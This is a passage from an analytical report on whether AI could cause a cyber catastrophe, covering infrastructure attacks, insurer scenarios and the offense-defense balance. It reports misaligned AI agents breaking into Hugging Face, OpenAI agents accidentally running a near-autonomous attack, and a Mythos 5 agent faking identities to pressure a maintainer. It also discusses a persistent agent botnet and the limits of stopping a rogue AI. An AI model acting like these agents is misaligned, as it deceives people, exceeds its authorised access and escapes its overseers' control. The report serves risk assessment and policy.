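NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage showed that shared software can fail in many places at once. CrowdStrike's update crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, by Microsoft's count, but these were concentrated in large organizations, so the cost of crashing every machine can't be estimated by multiplying by a hundred. AI can also find flaws in software this widely used. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind 70% of websites, that had gone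 unnoticed for more than a decade (Wilson). For a catastrophe of this kind, an attacker would have to find such a flaw first, write an exploit that works on most of the setups in use, and choose to destroy rather than steal before the patches arrive. People have done each of these things, but not all of them together on that scale.

Operational technology used to be protected partly because it was hard to understand. The United States and Israel spent years on Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, and built a physical copy of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it on. Wilson reports that experts think the balance between hackers and defenders has so far shifted most in this area. But the water and freezer attacks are weak evidence of expertise, because the attackers could reach the controllers over the internet, and those in France mostly had to press "defrost".

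Making a refinery explode is a different task. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware now called Triton, but they made a mistake and the plant shut itself down. AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes by explaining unfamiliar equipment and checking their code, but it is still an assumption that this help can replace knowledge of the particular plant and tests on real hardware.

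The argument from restoration would be weaker if an attack overwhelmed repair crews, since a country has enough engineers and spare parts for ordinary failures but not for hundreds at once. Attackers may already have the access they would need. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. AI removes another constraint, the number of skilled people. A median run of Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 10,000 attempts at that price would cost about $1.7 million. Real targets would cost more, but the expense would be unlikely to stop a state.

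Nobody has shown a cascade in which hospitals, water, power and telephones fail together and each failure delays the repair of the others. The attacks of 2026 hit hundreds of sites, but the sites did not depend on one another, and most could switch to manual work.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research institute RAND, found that an AI would have great difficulty wiping out humanity, but did not rule it out. The report lists control over key physical systems that run on computers among the abilities the AI would need, so hacking could be a step toward extinction but would not cause it on its own.

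*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, considers a "splendid first cyber strike", in which a country uses advanced AI to disable a rival's ability to retaliate in kind. Even if such a strike killed few people directly, it might destabilize the world enough to fit Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. AI's ability to find zero-days supports the scenario's first step, but the scenario also assumes, without evidence, that one attack could disable every relevant system of a prepared military.

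### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed his view on this question considerably within a year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". He expected AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat, but gave them less attention because he thought they were much less likely to kill people and that defenders had at least some hope of keeping up. By June, after Mythos Preview, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity" and could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

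In September he responded to the Hugging Face break-in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone else controls remotely.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. In January, Amodei compared how many people malicious humans could kill with AI's help. In September, he described misaligned agents and measured the damage in money. He wrote that a swarm "could" do this damage if it were more capable than the one at Hugging Face and just as misaligned, but he did not predict that it would happen. Still, damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

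Parts of the scenario have already happened. Roughly 700 agents divided up the work of the Hugging Face attack and shared what they found, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, summarized in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). But Hugging Face shut them out within days. Nobody has shown that agents could keep control of millions of machines of different kinds while the owners, internet providers and governments tried to remove them.

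Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security professionals about the warning, and they disagreed. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. The chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running agents, which need a model and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet runs almost free on its victims' machines. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and someone has to pay to run an open one.

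The objection about computing power is weaker than it sounds, because agents could steal computing time or write an ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and needs no AI to spread. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents wouldn't need the whole internet, since breaking into a few widely used software providers would have global effects. He is probably right that this is the more realistic danger, since NotPetya spread through a compromised software provider.

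If a worm got out of control, there would be no good last resort for stopping it. In a 2025 paper, RAND's Michael Vermeer examined drastic options for fighting a rogue AI, including shutting down the global internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses and releasing other AI programs to hunt it. He found none that seemed likely to work reliably without grave risks of its own.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, takes a position between the two camps. He told Wilson that the threat falls short of what people like to imagine but is "worse than most people realise". Like many professionals, he thinks talk of worst cases distracts from the AI-assisted crime and cyberwarfare already under way. He believes defenders can win but won't, so he is forecasting large, repeated losses rather than a single disaster.

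### What insurers expect

Insurers have a commercial reason to estimate the worst case. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 power-plant generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without electricity, some for weeks. It estimates the economic loss at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it within the range of one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive.

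In 2023, the two partners modeled an attack on a major financial payments system. They estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, less than 1% of what it produces in that time. The estimate is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

Both scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they don't show that such an attack is likely, because the modelers assumed that it succeeds and then calculated the consequences. They didn't examine the hard part, which is whether anyone could damage 50 generators at once, and AI might change that.

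In *Generative AI: Transforming the cyber landscape* (2024), Lloyd's expected smaller losses to become more frequent, severe and varied for 12 to 24 months, then level off as defenses caught up. That period ended in early 2026, but Orange Cyberdefense's count of extortion attacks shows no sign of leveling off.

Insurers' contracts may be better evidence than their models of how large cyber losses could get. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers are willing to cover bounded losses but have decided they can't afford to cover losses beyond that.

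### How official forecasts and expert opinion have moved

In January 2024, Britain's NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In 2025, it extended its outlook to 2027 and expected attacks to become more frequent and intense, but thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out something very close to such an attack, though by accident and not for a criminal or a state.

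The agency now expects AI-enabled attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its chief, Richard Horne, warned of food shortages, homes without power and bankrupt businesses if organizations keep using outdated technology. Yet in the same annual report, the agency says AI is more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities (ABC News). That fits the evidence from real attacks so far and describes what most attackers will do, but it is already out of date as an account of what the best models can do.

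The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, was also cautious. It found that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but that no one had reported an attack that AI carried out on its own from start to finish. By July 2026, at least one such attack had been reported.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). After the water attacks, the US cyber-defense agency CISA told utilities to take their industrial controllers off the internet (Stanciuc, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, 2026), which would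 help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Surveys of experts rarely cover catastrophe. The closest regular series is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, which polls executives and security leaders. In the 2024 edition, about 56% expected generative AI to favor attackers over the next two years, and 9% expected it to favor defenders. The share who named AI as the biggest influence on cybersecurity in the coming year rose from 66% in the 2025 edition to 94% in 2026. These answers show that professionals now take AI very seriously, but respondents could have given them whether they expected widespread ordinary extortion or a national blackout.

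## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, which can then fix it. Most of the routes to catastrophe require attackers to have working exploits for software or equipment that many organizations share. Better models could make a cyber catastrophe less likely if they help defenders fix flaws in these shared systems before anyone exploits them. If AI helps attackers more, each new model increases the danger and strengthens the case for holding models back.

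### One balance or many?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. If attacking is easy, states have more to fear from each other and more reason to strike first. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to defeat a defender who has spent a given amount. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. In cyberspace, many officials assume the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender has to protect.

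Rebecca Slayton (2017) objects in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that cyberspace has no single balance between offense and defense. What an operation costs each side depends on how complex its goal is and how well each side manages its technology. She thinks attackers have mostly succeeded because their goals were simple and the defenders were badly managed. Stuxnet had a harder goal and probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and by her estimate it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Much of the expense was for intelligence, because engineers often pass on the details of running a plant without writing them down. But she warns against complacency, since the fate of the nuclear program was worth far more to both sides than the operation cost them.

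Her objection still holds, because a better model does not give a badly run hospital more staff or newer machines. But she also found that skilled labor made up most of the cost on both sides, and AI is making some of that labor much cheaper. The balance can therefore shift even if the organizations don't change.

### Why more skill can help attackers first and defenders later

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both improve at once. It compares defense to building a wall along a border, where half a wall does little good because attackers can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its usefulness. Similarly, if attackers and defenders each search a large program briefly, they will mostly find different flaws, leaving the attackers with many that the defenders missed. If both search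 much harder, the defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only the attackers know. Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so AI could favor attackers at first and defenders later.

As a simple illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find a share *p* of them, and users install a share *q* of the defender's patches. The attacker finds 100 × *p* flaws, each with a *p* × *q* chance of having been patched. That leaves, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *pq*) flaws the attacker can use.

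| Share of flaws each side finds (*p*) | Usable flaws if users install every patch (*q* = 1) | Usable flaws if users install half (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

The middle column is Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula for two sides that make equal efforts. The number of usable flaws rises, peaks when each side finds half, and then falls sharply. In the right-hand column, the number never falls, so slow patching can cancel the defender's whole gain. The peak comes at *p* = 1/(2*q*), so if users install half the patches or fewer, better tools keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw.

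The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make it too optimistic. Attackers can locate a patched flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If they learned of every patched flaw this way, the last figure in the table would rise from 49.5 to 54. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and an attacker may need only one useful flaw, or none if an employee gives away a password.

The model also omits factors that help the defender. A software maker has the source code and can search it before release, but the model treats both sides as equally skilled. It treats their discoveries as independent, although two sides that use similar AI systems will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender.

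### From "overhyped" to "no single answer"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied this question since before language models could hack. Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, called machine learning "overhyped and yet still important". They thought most attackers had little need for it because ordinary automated tools were enough. They expected the advantage to go to whichever attackers or defenders had the resources and expertise to use machine learning well. Their view of what most attackers need has held up fairly well, since criminals still break in by phishing. But they were writing when people still did most of the work of exploiting unknown flaws.

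In the phishing model from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), AI-written emails raised an attacker's chance of getting in unnoticed from 28% to 84%, but better automated detection brought it back to 28%.

Lohn and Jackson's work on patching supports the lesson of the 100-flaw model more directly. About 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch when they became public, but after 100 days only about half of machines had the patches for half of all vulnerabilities. Lohn and Jackson imagined tools that wrote both exploits and patches instantly. With those tools, 30% more systems would be exposed by day 100 than without them, because administrators would still take as long as before to install the patches.

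Lohn and Jackson also questioned whether defenders can ever find nearly every flaw. Automated tools of the time, which mostly flooded programs with odd inputs until something crashed, soon ran out of new flaws to find, but groups of human researchers kept finding more, with no clear end. Lohn and Jackson concluded that a tool that is only faster helps defenders, while one that searches as creatively as people do may do more harm than good.

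Current AI models look more like the second kind. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, after earlier tests with a Claude Opus model had found 22, so the earlier search was far from complete. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more hopefully that Mythos found the easiest flaws and that severe flaws tend to be superficial, so defenders should win in the long run, after a dangerous period of slow patching. Nobody knows how many flaws are left, so it is hard to say how long that period will last.

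In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine standard arguments for each side's advantage and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each one. He listed 44 likely effects and concluded that no single answer covers them all. For example, cheaper attacks might mean more stolen data but shorter outages, and it isn't obvious which side that favors.

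*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains the main ways AI could affect attackers and defenders. Defenders have more routine work than they can handle, such as updating code, checking settings and reading alerts, and AI could do much of it. They also control the systems, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. But their work has to be reliable, because a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack, while attackers can usually fail and try again. AI also gives unskilled people better attack tools and removes some of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers.

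Lohn thought the balance would shift most toward attackers if AI became good at finding new vulnerabilities or inventing new tactics. AI has since become good at finding new vulnerabilities. He recommended paying for software that programmers can mathematically prove is secure, and for "live patching", which fixes a system without restarting it. He also wanted operators to keep manual controls and practice using them.

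In May 2025 he still considered layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic had reported the Chinese espionage campaign, he was warning that AI-assisted attackers threatened those defenses, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

Other researchers disagree about which side AI helps more. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from automation because offense depends on creative deception. That argument is less reassuring now that a Mythos 5 agent has invented fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, although the maintainer turned it down. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says AI has traditionally helped defenders but may now help attackers more,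 partly because the most capable systems are getting expensive to run.

### What defenders gained in 2026

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April, it gave a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations access through Project Glasswing. It committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the American AI policy institute IAPS. Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

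Software makers then issued patches at record rates over the summer. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system most servers run, fixed more than a thousand in October alone. Many were probably minor, because since 2024 the developers have counted almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability. Britain's NCSC also tested AI on government networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some critical.

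In early November, officials had still not seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC has since reported one, without giving numbers. A large rise might have come sooner if attackers had gained as much as defenders from the new models, so the summer's evidence suggests that defenders gained more. But patch counts measure only how many flaws the makers have found and fixed (*p* in the 100-flaw model), not the share of patches that users install (*q*).

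### Why attackers may still gain more

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon started from a maxim he credits to security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware reports back. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made anything safer.

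Failure can also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense. He advises organizations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize reports for human analysts.

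This argument is strong for changes to live systems but weaker for finding flaws before release, when a software maker can test a fix without risking anyone's business. It is also weaker for detection, where Hugging Face's AI tools helped catch OpenAI's agents. The NCSC's own annual report in November said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but added that this would take investment and discipline. Both positions can be true if defenders have an advantage that most of them don't yet use.

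Defenders are weakest in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, where an attack is most likely to kill people. Many operators can't install patches quickly. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run these systems, in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half named fear of downtime as a main obstacle, and about as many said they lacked staff or expertise. Some older equipment gets no patches at all because its maker has stopped supporting it, so any flaws AI finds there will stay unpatched. Glasswing also appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial controllers, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

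Attackers are also getting faster. IAPS reports that the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The real change is probably smaller. If the figures group vulnerabilities by year of disclosure, the recent averages are too low because they leave out exploitation that hasn't happened yet. But even a delay of several weeks is too short for an operator that patches once a quarter.

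Restricting the best models gives defenders only a limited head start. IAPS estimated that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were about seven months behind American ones, similar to the gap AISI measured on its simulated company network. On that basis, IAPS expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Defenders can find and fix many flaws in seven months, but if half of all machines still lack half the patches after 100 days, many would remain exposed when the head start ended. Cheap open models also help defenders, especially volunteers who maintain open-source software and were never invited into Glasswing, but they still have to find time to write and test the fixes.

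### The cost of patching in a hurry

Defenders' rush to fix software bugs may already have caused serious damage. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed in 70 countries, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down, and the United States grounded flights nationwide. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) describes the grounding as the longest since the September 11, 2001, attacks. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack. Wilson reports that US officials blamed the rush to update software when organizations were finding bugs faster than their systems could take the fixes.

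The explanations for the individual failures fit that account only loosely. Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and a later network change (Frank, 2026, *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*). The aviation agency was investigating its failure with a contractor that had been installing a new router (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Neither sounds like a security patch, though pressure to work through a backlog of fixes could make mistakes in other maintenance more likely. The independent US board that used to investigate major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the public may never get a full explanation.

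Whatever caused these outages, faulty updates are a real danger, as CrowdStrike's showed in 2024. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the same warning from former security officials after the November failures. Administrators risk an outage if they install a patch untested, but the flaw stays open while they test it. Lohn and Jackson suggested in 2022 that better methods of testing patches could make administrators confident enough to install them sooner. Improving those methods may now be a more useful job for AI than finding more flaws.
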